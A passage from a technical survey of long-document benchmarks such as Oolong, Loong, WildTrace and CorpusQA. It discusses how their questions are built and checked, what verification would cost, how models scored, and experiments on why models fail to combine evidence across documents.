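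Label errors probably do limited damage, however. An input of 128,000 tokens holds about 320 film reviews, so on average about two would have a clearly wrong label and about nine a disputed one. Errors in opposite directions cancel in a count, and a handful of wrong labels rarely changes which category is more common. If the reference count is still off by two, Oolong's partial credit gives a model that counts perfectly more than half a point. Bertsch and colleagues also gave some models the existing labels along with the texts, so that wrong labels could no longer lower their scores. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points. Label errors can't have lowered these models' scores by much more than that, and part of the rise must come from the models no longer making their own classification mistakes.

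The synthetic inputs are unlike anything a person would normally read, although a company with thousands of customer messages might ask similar questions. For the realistic half of Oolong, Bertsch and colleagues used transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which a group plays the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. An episode lasts four to five hours, and its transcript averages 55,000 tokens. A fan project, CritRoleStats, records the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand. Bertsch and colleagues turned these statistics into questions, such as how many times a character rolled the dice over several episodes. The inputs contain up to 24 episodes and 1.3 million tokens.

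To produce the same answers from scratch, someone would have to watch about 100 hours of video for the longest inputs. The fans had already done this for their own enjoyment, with several rounds of checking. They cared about the results, which people paid by the question may not. The conversation is unscripted and full of digressions, and players sometimes revise an earlier event, so a model can't find the rolls with a simple search.

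Public statistics could have been in the models' training data. Bertsch and colleagues tested this by asking three recent models 100 of the questions, giving them the episode numbers but not the transcripts. The best run got six right. They attributed these to lucky guesses and common answers, such as "attack" for the most frequent type of roll. In the actual test, models don't even get the episode numbers.

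The fans' statistics don't perfectly match the transcripts, though, because they describe the show. A roll that viewers could see but nobody mentioned would be in the statistics but not in the text. The fans must also have had conventions for unclear cases, such as a roll that a player takes back, and a model that counts these differently would be marked wrong. The highest achievable score on the realistic half is therefore below 100%, unlike on the synthetic half, and nobody has measured it.

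### Which questions each method allows

A program can compute an answer only if the question reduces to a table of numbers or categories. Long documents then usually contribute a line or two each, as in Loong's financial questions. CorpusQA's table has no column that would show which of five annual reports is the most pessimistic. Models and people working together can write such questions, as could LongBench v2's writers, but the checks then depend on someone noticing what is missing.

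The synthetic half of Oolong comes closest to combining the two, because a model has to judge each text and a program still computes the answer. This works because the texts are short and people had already judged them for other purposes. With documents as long as Loong's, people would have to read each one in full and record a judgment about it. For a collection the size of Loong's, that would take the same 1,000 or so hours of reading, and some of the judgments would be disputable.

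## Checking that no document can be dropped

To check that a question needs all of its documents, someone has to take evidence away and see whether a reader can still answer it, separately for each question. Confirming that the reference answer is correct doesn't show that every document is needed.

WildTrace (July 2026), which Chen and colleagues built from incident reports and lesser-known novels, has an unusually thorough set of such checks. Each question is about one long source, so the checks test whether a reader needs every clue (a passage that supports the answer) rather than every document. Most of the checks would also work for separate documents with small changes.

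### Nine checks

Chen and colleagues cut a source into overlapping windows of about 25,000 characters, have a model record the people, events and dates in each, and link related records. A set of linked passages becomes the hidden evidence, and a model then uses it to write a question, an answer and a marking scheme. The result has to pass nine checks.

| Purpose | Test in WildTrace | Equivalent for separate documents |
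|---|---|---|
| No-document probe | Strong models must fail to give the core of the answer without the source. | The same |
| Source support | The cited passages must support every fact in the answer. | The same |
| Relevance | Every fact that earns marks must bear on the question. | The same |
| Answer core | Several models answer with all the clues, and the facts they share become the core. | The same |
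| Deletion | Removing any one clue must break the reasoning or leave the answer open. | Remove one document at a time. |
| Single clue | No clue alone may give the core of the answer. | Give the model one document at a time. |
| Local bypass | No single statement may replace the chain of reasoning. | No document, such as an industry survey, may state the combined result. |
| Spread | The clues must be far enough apart in the text. | Several documents must contain evidence. |
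| Answerability | Strong models must succeed when they receive all the clues. | Give the model the evidence from every document. |

Some of these checks only work in combination. A question too vague to answer would pass every deletion test, because readers would fail with or without the missing clue. The answerability check rules out such questions.

Extra facts in a reference answer can also make a clue look necessary. Suppose the reference answer to "Which company earned the most?" also mentioned that company E earned 9 million dollars. A reader without E's report would lose marks, so a deletion test would wrongly count the report as strongly needed. Chen and colleagues remove such extra facts and compare what a single clue reveals with only the core of the answer.

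The single-clue test gives the models that do much of the judging another chance to detect that one passage is enough. A perfect reader wouldn't need the test, because if four of five clues can't settle the answer, one can't either.

### Two episodes in a novel

One WildTrace question, about a novel of roughly 950,000 tokens, requires comparing two episodes in which missing communication makes an innocent person look guilty. In one, Jack Tanerton sails on the ship *Rose of Delhi*. In the other, people dispute Mamie Lee's marriage to James West. The answer depends on five clues.

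| Position in the novel | Clue | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2% | Aunt Dean burns Jack's farewell letter and the Rector's letter telling him not to sail. | Someone suppressed the letters on purpose. |
| 9.3% | Jack seems disobedient and is nearly disinherited. | The consequence for Jack |
| 80.2% | Mamie returns with a child but no proof of marriage. | The reason people doubt her |
| 81.5% | James returns with a marriage certificate from Bristol. | The proof that she told the truth |
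| 81.6% | James had written to Ireland, and was then wounded in battle. | The reason for his silence |

A full answer has to contrast the causes, which were deliberate suppression in Jack's case and missing proof and failed contact in Mamie's. A reader needs the passages about Jack to learn that someone destroyed the letters, and the passages about Mamie to compare his case with hers.

The second and third clues seem less important. A reader already knows from the question that both people look guilty and that Mamie's marriage is in dispute, which is most of what these two passages add. The deletion rule still admits them because it accepts any clue whose removal makes the answer uncertain, even if the clue is only weakly needed.

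Answering the question also requires very little of the novel. The two episodes are about 670,000 tokens apart, but the clues within each are close together. The two stretches of text from first clue to last total about 14,000 tokens, or 1.5% of the book. A model can also miss one episode and still earn marks. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 missed Mamie's side of the comparison and received 45.7 out of 100.

### From 3,506 candidates to 481

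Only 13.7% of the candidates became part of WildTrace. The no-document probe rejected 38% of them, or about 1,330. Of the remaining 2,170 or so, about 22% survived the other checks, human review and deduplication. The common faults listed by Chen and colleagues include questions that a single passage could answer, facts that went beyond the source, and plausible but unsupported causal links. Reviewers could repair a faulty candidate instead of rejecting it.

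A strict deletion rule can also reject good questions. Suppose a question needs all of its documents, but a model missing any one of them still guesses correctly 10% of the time. If the rule requires a wrong answer after every deletion, a question with five documents passes 59% of the time (0.9^5), and one with 11 passes 31% of the time. It is therefore better to check, as WildTrace does, whether the remaining evidence determines the answer than whether a model gets it right.

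### What changes with separate documents

Chen and colleagues' deletion test starts from a list of clues, which causes two problems for showing that every document is needed.

The list leaves out weakly needed documents that contribute nothing to the answer. If a question asks which of the five companies earned more than 10 million, and B and E did not, the question would pass even though nobody had tested the reports of B and E.

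A clue may also be repeated elsewhere in the source, as Yuan and colleagues often found, so removing it from the list doesn't prove that a reader of the full text would need that passage. Removing each whole document in turn, while keeping the full text of the others, avoids both problems because it tests every document and leaves any copies in the others available.

*XL-DocBench* (2026) has a check that comes closer to this. The benchmark has 1,519 questions about professional documents, 165 of which are about several related files. Its makers, at Wuhan University and Microsoft, arrange each file as a tree of chapters and sections and join related files under one root. One model drafts a question from several branches, and another judges whether the question becomes unanswerable when any one branch is missing.

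Human experts later read the documents and marked the pages that support each answer. They marked only one page for 416 questions, or 27%, even though the drafts had to draw on several branches. On average, they marked 2.3 pages per question, whereas the automatic process had proposed 9.1. One likely reason is that the check uses chapter summaries, which can omit a sentence that answers the question by itself. The process also rewrites the question after the check, using more detailed text, and the new wording may need less evidence.

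The experts' count probably makes the questions look somewhat more local than they are. For 218 questions, the correct response is that the documents contain no answer, which a reader can confirm only by checking many pages that nobody would mark as evidence. Even so, a model's judgment that every branch matters is not enough on its own, and *XL-DocBench* acknowledges that the check does not prove that the evidence is minimal.

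*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a weaker rule. It hides each piece of evidence in turn, such as a paragraph or a table, and calls the piece crucial if a model then answers wrongly. It keeps a question if at least one piece is crucial, so the others may be dispensable. The questions have 2.57 pieces of evidence on average, and the paper's counts imply that about 1.57 are crucial, so roughly two in five are not. Sharma and colleagues' deletion test gave a similar result.

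The list of evidence can also be too short, and a check that only goes through the list would never test a missing page. For *DocScope* (2026), four annotators examined 150 cases taken from three models' results to see whether the benchmark's evidence lists had missed anything. They found that an indispensable page was missing in four cases (2.67%). The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 1% to 7%.

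### What it would cost for Loong

Belcak and colleagues used 272 million input tokens to run Loong's 1,600 questions once with all the documents, or 170,000 tokens per question. Loong's published average is 110,000, probably because the tokens are counted differently. At Claude Opus 4.5's price of $5 per million input tokens, one pass costs about $1,360.

At this rate, removing each of 11 documents in turn uses as much input as ten full passes. That is 2.7 billion tokens, compared with 1.8 billion at the published average. The 2.7 billion tokens cost $13,600 for one model and one attempt. The table compares this check with other ways of checking the same questions.

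| Check | Runs per question | Input tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All documents, no deletion | 1 | 272 million | $1,360 |
| Remove each document in turn | 11 | 2.7 billion | $13,600 |
| The same, with caching | 11 | 2.7 billion, half of it cached | About $7,500 |
| Supply only 11 passages of 1,000 tokens and remove each in turn | 11 | 176 million | $880 |
| Try every subset of the documents | 2,048 | 279 billion | $1.4 million |

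Caching works because a model's internal results for a piece of text depend only on what comes before it. If two inputs begin the same way, the provider can store the results for the shared part and reuse them. Removing the last document then requires almost no new processing, while removing the first means processing the other ten again. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) shows that caching saves about half the computation. Cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price for Claude Opus 4.5, so the bill falls by slightly less than half.

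Liu, Kandpal and Raffel combine caching with other methods to make deletion tests more than 300 times faster. They use a small model to approximate a large one, and they remove text in groups, then examine only the groups that mattered in more detail. Grouping saves time because most of the text usually has little influence on the answer, so it saves little if a question needs all 11 documents. Their method also measures how much less likely the model's own answer becomes when text is removed, which shows what influenced the model rather than what the question requires.

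A deletion test is informative only for questions that the model answers correctly with all the documents. Claude Opus 4.5 got full marks on 39% of Loong's questions in Belcak and colleagues' full-input run. For the other 61%, removing a document could at most turn one imperfect answer into another. A model's answers also vary between attempts, so the tester would have to repeat the runs to be sure that the deletion caused a wrong answer. Running three models three times each would cost about $122,000 without caching.

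Testing every subset would reveal more about redundancy, such as two reports that can replace each other, but testing the 55 pairs among 11 documents would usually be enough to find such cases.

### Deleting a row instead of a document

If a program computed the reference answer from a table, it can check the question without a model. Lu and colleagues created CorpusQA's answers in this way. In the earlier example about earnings per share, the query returned companies A and C but not B, whose basic and diluted figures were both 0.80. To test whether the question needs B's report, the program runs the same query without B's row:

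`SELECT company_name FROM financials WHERE basic_eps > diluted_eps AND company_name <> 'B';`

The answer is still A and C. Removing A's row changes it to C, and removing C's row changes it to A, so the reports of A and C are strongly needed. For several hundred companies, the program runs several hundred queries, each taking a fraction of a second.

Changing a row can distinguish a weakly needed report from an irrelevant one, while deleting it leaves the answer the same in both cases. If B's basic earnings were 0.85 instead of 0.80, B would join the list, so a reader who skipped B's report couldn't be sure of the answer. A report is irrelevant only if no possible value in its row would change the result. If the question is whether every company has higher basic than diluted earnings, B alone makes the answer "no". No change to A's or C's figures could alter that, so neither of their reports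 is needed.

This test also shows that the answers to some questions depend less on each document as the number of documents grows. This is true of questions that ask for a maximum, and even more so of questions that compare two groups' averages. In a group of 150 universities, changing one graduation rate from 80% to zero lowers the group's average by only about half a percentage point. Unless the two averages are nearly equal, a model could misread or skip any one university and still name the right group.

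The same method works for Loong's citation questions, where a program can remove one paper from the list of links and recompute the longest chain. The method doesn't work for questions about which verdict fits which case, because no table contains an answer that a program can recompute.

The program also checks only the table, not the documents. Deleting a company's row for 2022 can change the answer even if its 2023 report repeats the figure, in which case the 2022 report may not be needed. Searching the other documents for the deleted value would catch many of these copies but miss those in a different format, such as a figure given as 4,003 in thousands of dollars in one report and as $4.0 million in another.

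### Cheaper filters

Some benchmark makers use measures that tend to accompany need but don't test for it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *HMARS*, wanted questions whose evidence is widely spread within a document. They had GPT-5.1 write questions about 29 documents from LongBench v2 and divided the documents into passages of 1,024 tokens. They then kept the questions that met two conditions:

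- The list of supporting passages contains at least four.
- A search program that fetches as many passages as the list contains finds no more than half of them.

The 195 remaining questions have 8.6 supporting passages on average, and the search program found about a third of them. This filter takes very little compute because it needs no model runs beyond those that write the questions.

But a model often didn't need the passages that the search program missed. When the program fetched 20 passages, it found 57% of the supporting ones, and GPT-5.1 answered about 76% of the questions correctly (61% to 95%, depending on the type). When the program fetched ten passages, it found a third of the supporting ones, and the model still answered about 63% correctly. The filter doesn't test whether a model can answer without any documents, so some of these answers may have come from memory. Some passages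 listed as supporting may also have been unnecessary. In another setting, the program fetched five larger passages and again found 57% of the evidence, but the model answered only about half the questions correctly, so the share of evidence found is a poor guide to whether a question is answerable.

The search condition measures how hard the evidence is for one search program to find. A question can be hard to search for because it shares few words with the text, even if one passage answers it. The example question from Li, Zheng and colleagues is about a decline in biodiversity "based on Sections 3, 5, and 7". The section numbers tell a human reader exactly where to look but give little help to a search program that matches meaning. The example also lists only three supporting passages, one fewer than the stated minimum.

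### Counting the papers behind each question

Counting the documents that each answer draws on can reveal a good deal, even without deleting any. In *LitTraceQA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for the 4,978 questions they had collected about scientific papers, and found that 1,750 (35%) rest on a single paper. This is by design, since single-paper questions are one of the benchmark's two declared types. They still usefully test whether a system can find the right paper in a large pool.

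The count matters because a single score combines both kinds of question. A system that answered every single-paper question and no others would score 35% without combining two papers. Liu, Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the single-paper questions separately, or removing them, when the aim is to measure reasoning across papers.

The other 65% of questions may not need every paper on their lists. The lists come from annotations that a model wrote with each question. Automatic checks confirmed that the evidence came from the listed papers, which shows that the papers support the answer but not that all of them are needed.

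Some questions may not need any papers. Liu, Wang and colleagues asked three models to answer without the papers and removed the questions that the models could answer reliably, but they kept 1,898 questions (38%) that one of the three had answered correctly. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, since 61% of the collection is multiple choice. WildTrace's stricter probe would remove more than a third of the collection.

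## Scores of models given the whole input

The simplest way to run a long-document benchmark is to put all the documents in the model's context window and ask the question. Models have improved a lot at this since 2024, but when an answer draws on many documents, they still often get some part of it wrong.

### Loong in 2024

Wang and colleagues published the first Loong results in June 2024. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with an average score of 55.37 out of 100 and full marks on 27% of the questions. GPT-4o came second, with an average of 53.47 and full marks on 26%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, averaged 36.31, although it had scored 88.3 on RULER, a benchmark that consists mostly of artificial tasks.

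Scores depended heavily on the type of task. GPT-4o got full marks on 62% of the locating questions, whose evidence is in one document. It did so on 28% of the comparison and chain-of-reasoning questions, and on 9% of the clustering questions, which ask the model to sort documents into groups. Gemini 1.5 Pro also got full marks on 9% of the clustering questions.

The table gives each model's average score and perfect rate by input length.

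| Input length in tokens | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 to 50,000 | 70.40, 44% | 63.36, 34% |
| 50,000 to 100,000 | 58.38, 29% | 55.56, 26% |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | 46.95, 19% | 52.05, 24% |
| 200,000 to 250,000 | 31.11, 7% | 50.70, 25% |

GPT-4o's decline has at least two causes. One is that more than a third of the text in the longest band didn't fit in its context window. Gemini 1.5 Pro's window fit all of the text, and its average fell by 13 points, compared with 39 for GPT-4o.

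GPT-4o lost 12 points between the first two length bands, even though all the documents fit in its context window in both. Its score on locating questions rose slightly, from 85.67 to 86.76, while its clustering score fell from 57 to 48 and its chain-of-reasoning score from 82 to 62. The drop therefore came from questions that require combining documents.

Wang and colleagues conclude that a model's usable input length is well below its advertised window. They may be right, but longer inputs in Loong probably also contain more documents, so a model has more chances to make a mistake even if it reads each one equally well. The mix of questions also changes with length. Gemini's chain-of-reasoning score rose from 58 to 69 in the longest band, possibly because citation chains made up 41 of the 112 chain-of-reasoning questions in the third band and only 6 of 57 in the longest.

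### Average score and perfect rate

An answer that puts 10 of 11 companies in the right groups can earn a good score, which raises the average but not the perfect rate. The gap between the two measures can grow with the number of documents an answer depends on.

Errors accumulate across documents in model answers, as they do in reference answers. If a model handles each of 11 documents correctly with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all 11 right with probability p^11. At p = 0.8, it handles 8.8 documents correctly on average but gives a perfect answer only 8.6% of the time. GPT-4o's 9% perfect rate on clustering therefore corresponds to about 80% accuracy per document. It would need about 94% to get half of its answers perfect.

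Results on a simpler test, Counting-Stars, suggest that this kind of calculation can work well. The test scatters 32 numbers through a long text, and the model must report all of them. Belcak and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the full text, and its mean score was 98.5%. If that is the share of numbers it recovered, and its mistakes were independent, it would report a perfect list 0.985^32 = 62% of the time. The actual figure was 65.1%. GPT 5.6 Sol's mean was 99.3%, for which the same calculation gives 80%, and the actual figure was 76.6%.

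For Loong's clustering questions, the 80% is much rougher, because it rests on these assumptions:

- Every question has 11 documents. This is only the average for the whole benchmark. If documents are about 10,000 tokens long in every band, the number ranges from about four in the shortest band to 23 in the longest. Allowing for this lowers the estimate to about 73%.
- Each document contributes one item to the answer, and any mistake costs full marks. This fits questions that group companies by size. It fits less well for the 42% of clustering questions that ask which papers cite a given paper, since the paper's own bibliography supplies much of the evidence.
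- All documents are equally difficult, and a mistake on one doesn't make a mistake on another more likely.
- The model makes no mistakes that affect the whole question, such as misunderstanding how to form the groups.
- The model received every document, and GPT-4 marked the answers correctly.

Some of these assumptions must be wrong. With the same estimate of document numbers, GPT-4o's perfect rates of 24%, 11% and 4% in the first three bands imply accuracies of 69%, 75% and 79% per document. This rise is more likely to come from mistakes that happen once per question, however many documents there are, than from GPT-4o reading each document better when it had more of them. Such mistakes make the per-document accuracy look too low when there are few documents.

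The average score doesn't fit the 80% either. If marks were proportional to the share of documents handled correctly, GPT-4o would have averaged about 80 on clustering instead of 44. Either GPT-4 deducted more marks than that for each mistake, or GPT-4o's mistakes were concentrated in some very bad answers. The 80% is therefore best understood as the perfect rate put in more familiar terms, not a measure of how well GPT-4o read each document.

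### Loong in 2026

In a November 2026 paper, Belcak and colleagues ran two newer models on all 1,600 Loong questions. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 70.1 and got full marks on 38.9% of the questions, while GPT 5.6 Sol averaged 79.3 and got full marks on 44.4%.

GPT 5.6 Sol's average score is 24 points above that of Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best result of 2024, and its share of perfect answers is 17 percentage points higher. Its imperfect answers also scored higher. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 55.37 with 27% of its answers perfect, so its imperfect answers averaged about 39. The same calculation gives 51 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 63 for GPT 5.6 Sol. More than half of GPT 5.6 Sol's answers in 2026 still fell short of full marks.

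Every Loong input fits in GPT 5.6 Sol's window of 1.05 million tokens, but some are too long for Claude Opus 4.5's window of 200,000, and the paper doesn't explain how the experiment handled them. The inputs for all 232 questions in Loong's longest band exceed Claude's limit. The paper's token counts run about 1.5 times as high as Loong's, so inputs above roughly 130,000 tokens by Loong's count may also be too long, including many of the 481 in the next-longest band. The paper lists 272.0 million input tokens for each model, but both figures may come from a single count of the original text, so they don't show whether Claude received shortened inputs.

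Missing documents probably don't explain all of Claude's deficit. The same paper tested both models on AA-LCR, which has 100 human-written questions about sets of real documents. The inputs average about 100,000 tokens, so most or all of them should have fit in both models' context windows. Claude answered 65% of the questions correctly, and GPT 5.6 Sol answered 82%.

Both models also wrote only short answers on Loong, about 190 tokens per question for Claude and 60 for GPT 5.6 Sol, which leaves almost no room for working through 11 documents step by step. On LongBench Pro, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 scored 56.07 when it answered directly and 69.87 when it reasoned first. The 2026 figures are therefore probably lower than these models could achieve with the full text and more reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 was also about a year old by then, so newer models may do better.

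### Inputs of different lengths

Input length affects the same model's scores differently on different benchmarks. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025, has a context window of about a million tokens and was tested on three benchmarks besides Loong.

| Benchmark | Score at the shorter length | Score at the longer length |
|---|---|---|
| LongBench Pro | 74.5 at 8,000 tokens | 71.8 at 256,000 |
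| CorpusQA | 80.2 at up to 128,000 | 50.7 at up to 1 million |
| Oolong, game transcripts | 60.0 at 55,000 | 47.1 at 175,000 |
| Oolong, synthetic | 88.1 at 8,000 | 25.1 at 128,000 |

The four rows use different scoring rules, so only the changes in score are comparable. The evidence a question needs grows with the input in CorpusQA and the synthetic half of Oolong, but not for the many LongBench Pro questions that need only a local part of the text.

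**CorpusQA.** Lu and colleagues asked 329 questions at each input length. With inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5 answered 82.0% correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 80.2% and the best open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, 78.1%. Answers received no partial credit, so these scores are more comparable to Loong's perfect rate than to its average score. Three models were tested with inputs of up to a million tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 80.2% to 50.7%, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from 77.8% to 37.3%, and the open model MiniMax-M1 from 71.0% to 11.6%.

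Gemini's accuracy fell from 80% on inputs averaging 92,500 tokens to 51% on inputs averaging 905,000 tokens, which should contain nearly ten times as many documents. If Gemini had a fixed chance of misreading each document, and every misreading spoiled the answer, its accuracy would have fallen further, to about 12%. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that the model reads less carefully when the input is long.

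It did much better than that, probably because many questions about large collections can still be answered correctly if a document is misread. The drop was 11 points on questions about universities and 33 to 39 points on the three sets about companies and real estate.

**Oolong.** Bertsch and colleagues later added newer models to their results. The table shows scores on the synthetic half.

| Model | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 | 128,000 |
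|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1 | 56.8 | 25.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 |

Gemini 3 Pro also scored highest on the game show transcripts, with 64.7 for one episode and 54.1 for three. Every model in the table got worse as the input grew. GPT-5.2 scored well below the older GPT-5, and Gemini 2.5 Pro went from near the top to near the bottom. Unfinished and refused answers explain much of these surprising rankings.

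In LongBench Pro, every model that Chen and colleagues compared scored 7.32 to 10.84 points higher on the partial-context tasks than on the full-context ones. The comparison is useful because both groups of tasks have similar documents and lengths, and each of the 11 main categories includes at least one task of each kind.

The gap doesn't isolate the difficulty of combining evidence, because the full-context group has three extra task types that might be hard for other reasons: finding every spelling mistake in a text, ranking words by how often they occur, and tracking changes step by step. Spelling mistakes, for example, are scattered through the text, but finding them doesn't require connecting passages.

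### Cut documents and unfinished answers

Benchmarks differ in how they shorten inputs that exceed a model's context window. Loong's evaluation leaves out whole documents, while LongBench Pro's removes text from the middle and keeps both ends. A model with a 128,000-token window reserves 8,000 tokens for its answer, so it receives less than half of a 256,000-token input. A model with a 256,000-token window reserves 32,000 tokens, so it misses an eighth of that input. Gemini 2.5 Pro received the whole input, which partly explains its steady scores.

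Oolong's averages count a model's score as zero at any input length beyond the model's limit. On the synthetic half, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B averaged 53.4 over all lengths and 66.7 over the four lengths at which it has a result.

These methods lower the score for a reason unrelated to combining evidence, and the effect is largest for questions that need every document. They are still reasonable ways to measure what a model can do with a long input, since a user with such an input would face the same limit.

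Output limits have a similar effect. A model that labels thousands of texts one by one can run out of tokens before it reaches an answer. On inputs of 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro ran out on 64% of the synthetic Oolong questions and Gemini 3 Pro on 45%. Each failure scored zero because Google's service returned nothing. On inputs of 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro ran out on only 11.8% of questions and its score rose slightly, but Bertsch and colleagues don't know why.

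DeepSeek-R1 scored only about 13 at every input length in the benchmark's synthetic half, worse than guessing, although it scored 47.9 on single-episode transcripts. Bertsch and colleagues had another model classify 2,400 of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning records, and 56.3% contained no answer. A higher reasoning setting helped GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, only on inputs of up to about 64,000 tokens.

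Other models left many questions unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the synthetic questions and got 44.5% of those right, for an overall score of 37%. GPT-5.2 attempted only 32% and got 52.8% of those right, for an overall score of 17%. Its low overall score mostly reflects its refusals, but its higher accuracy on the questions it attempted doesn't prove that it was better at counting, because it may have skipped the hardest ones.

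### Grading, arithmetic and memory

GPT-4 grades models' answers on Loong without seeing the documents. Its instructions define a perfect answer but don't specify how many marks to deduct for putting one company in the wrong group, so the average score depends on how harshly GPT-4 grades such errors. The perfect rate, the share of answers given full marks, depends less on this, but it is sensitive to wrong reference answers and to GPT-4 deducting marks for harmless differences in wording.

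The papers also use different judges. Lu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 decide whether each CorpusQA answer was equivalent to the reference, and they list this as a limitation because a model is less predictable than fixed rules. *Realize What Matters*, which tests systems that condense the documents first, marked both Loong and CorpusQA with gpt-5.4-mini. Belcak and colleagues don't name the judge they used for Loong. Differences in marking could therefore explain part of the gap between the 2024 and 2026 scores, but probably not the whole 24-point rise.

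LongBench Pro scores answers with formulas instead of a judge, and the formula differs by task. It scores sequencing tasks by the share of pairs in the right order, so a random order gets about half. Chen and colleagues report that models averaged above 80 on sequencing and 57.72 on aggregation, and conclude that aggregation is a weak point. Some of this gap may come from the more generous sequencing formula.

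Arithmetic is a bigger problem in CorpusQA than in Loong, whose questions mostly require sorting and comparing. More than three quarters of CorpusQA's questions are medium or hard, which means they require calculations or several conditions at once. One hard question asks for the average graduation rate of all universities that admit fewer than half of their applicants, and then for the universities whose rate is more than 15 percentage points above that average. A model could find every figure and still get the average slightly wrong. Lu and colleagues don't report accuracy by difficulty, so it is unclear how many mistakes are arithmetic errors.

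Models can also score higher by remembering documents from training. Most Loong documents date from 2024, so models released in late 2025 or 2026 could have seen them, and Belcak and colleagues report no scores without the documents. In the experiment mentioned earlier, gpt-5-mini answered almost none of 50 comparison questions from memory. This makes a large effect unlikely, but that model is smaller and the sample covered one task. CorpusQA's questions concern published figures, and the paper also reports no scores without the documents. Oolong tested models on its game transcript questions without the transcripts, and they almost always failed.

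### Interpreting high and low scores

GPT 5.6 Sol got full marks on 44.4% of Loong, or about 710 of its 1,600 questions. Only 250 of the questions are locating questions, which can be answered from a single passage, so it must have got full marks on at least 460 of the other 1,350, or 34%. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.5 got full marks on at least 28% of them. Unless the models recalled or guessed many of these answers, they must have used evidence from several documents.

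It is harder to show that the models used the whole input. In principle, GPT 5.6 Sol could have reached its total of 710 without a perfect answer to any of the 458 questions that make nearly every document strongly needed. This is very unlikely, but perfect rates by sub-task would be needed to show how well it did on those questions, and Belcak and colleagues report only the totals.

A high average score is even weaker evidence. Incomplete answers can earn partial credit, and Loong's average includes the locating questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50.77 on LongBench Pro's hardest questions, but it answered only 10.68% of them completely correctly in at least one of three attempts. This exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because Chen and colleagues defined the hardest questions as those that at most one of five strong models, including Gemini, could answer.

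A low score doesn't show which step failed. If a model fails a question that needs 11 documents, it may have missed one, misread a figure, combined the figures wrongly, run out of tokens or never received the whole input. Occasional misreadings can keep the perfect rate low even if the model combines the evidence flawlessly. To find the cause, researchers have to change one thing at a time, for example by giving the model the extracted figures and asking only for the final answer.

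## Experiments on why models fail to combine evidence

To answer a question about 11 documents, a model has to find the evidence in each one, read it correctly and combine it. Researchers have tried to separate these steps by making one of them easier, or by changing one property of the input, and measuring how much the score changes. Most of their inputs were short or contained only a few passages of evidence, so the results only partly apply to questions that require every document in a set of long ones.

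### Supplying the labels

Scores on the synthetic half of Oolong rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points when Bertsch and colleagues gave models the correct category of each text. A model asked how many of one user's messages were spam then only had to find that user's lines and count the ones marked as spam.

The gain was not consistently larger on long inputs, although mislabeling should lower scores more when there are more texts to label. GPT-5 nano also gained no more than the much stronger GPT-5, which suggests that GPT-5's lead doesn't come from better labeling. Bertsch and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is identifying and aggregating the relevant information.

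The experiment can't separate identifying from aggregating, because a model given labels still has to do both. The earlier experiment with agent logs comes closer to separating them. With every step of a log in view, Qwen3-32B counted reliably across about 14 events but not across about 53.

The labels also made little difference partly because the texts were easy. Bertsch and colleagues chose tasks they could easily do themselves, and had already screened out some of the hardest texts. Judging whether a 10,000-token annual report is pessimistic is much harder than recognizing spam, so reading errors could matter far more in long documents.

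For the game transcripts, they gave the models background knowledge instead, such as the level of each spell. GPT-5's score on single episodes rose by 3.5 points to 62.3, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose by 2.6 points to 53.2. Missing knowledge of the game is therefore a small part of the problem. The models still had to notice each roll or spell in hours of conversation, so the result doesn't show how many rolls or spells they misread.

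### Reasoning that never reaches an answer

Some failures on Oolong happen before a model combines any evidence. In DeepSeek-R1's case, 56.3% of its reasoning records contained no answer. About three quarters of the records stopped mid-sentence, and in 26.6% the model considered whether the task was impossible. GPT-5.6 Luna classified the records, and people who checked a small sample agreed with it 85% to 96% of the time.

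Bertsch and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek-R1 labels every text before deciding which ones matter. If each text takes up 50 tokens, a 128,000-token input holds about 2,500 texts, and a model that writes 20 tokens about each has written 50,000 before it starts counting. This can't be the whole explanation, since DeepSeek-R1 scored just as badly on short inputs. But it beat GPT-5 nano and o4-mini on the transcripts, where most questions depend on dozens of details rather than thousands.

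Reasoning before answering raises some models' scores and lowers others'. Among the Allen Institute for AI's open Olmo models, versions that reason first scored far higher than versions that answer directly. The reasoning version of the small Qwen3-4B scored close to zero because it almost always used its whole allowance of up to 256,000 output tokens without answering. On inputs of equal length, Gemini 3 Pro was right less often when it reasoned for longer, though harder questions could explain both the longer reasoning and the mistakes.

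These are observations of failures, not controlled comparisons, but they show that a model can score low because it budgets its output poorly. This should matter little for Loong's typical question, which needs notes on about 11 documents, but it could matter a lot for questions about hundreds of documents, like some of CorpusQA's.

### More documents in the same number of tokens

Adding documents to an input usually makes it longer, so either change could explain a lower score. *More Documents, Same Length* (Levy, Mazor and colleagues, 2025) varied the number of documents while keeping the input length fixed.

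Levy and colleagues used MuSiQue, which has 20 paragraphs per question, and the similar 2WikiMultiHopQA, which has ten. Two to four of the paragraphs contain the evidence, and the rest are distractors on related topics. They removed distractors in stages until only the supporting paragraphs remained. At each stage, they extended the remaining paragraphs with surrounding text from the same Wikipedia pages, which restored the input's original length and kept the evidence in roughly the same position.

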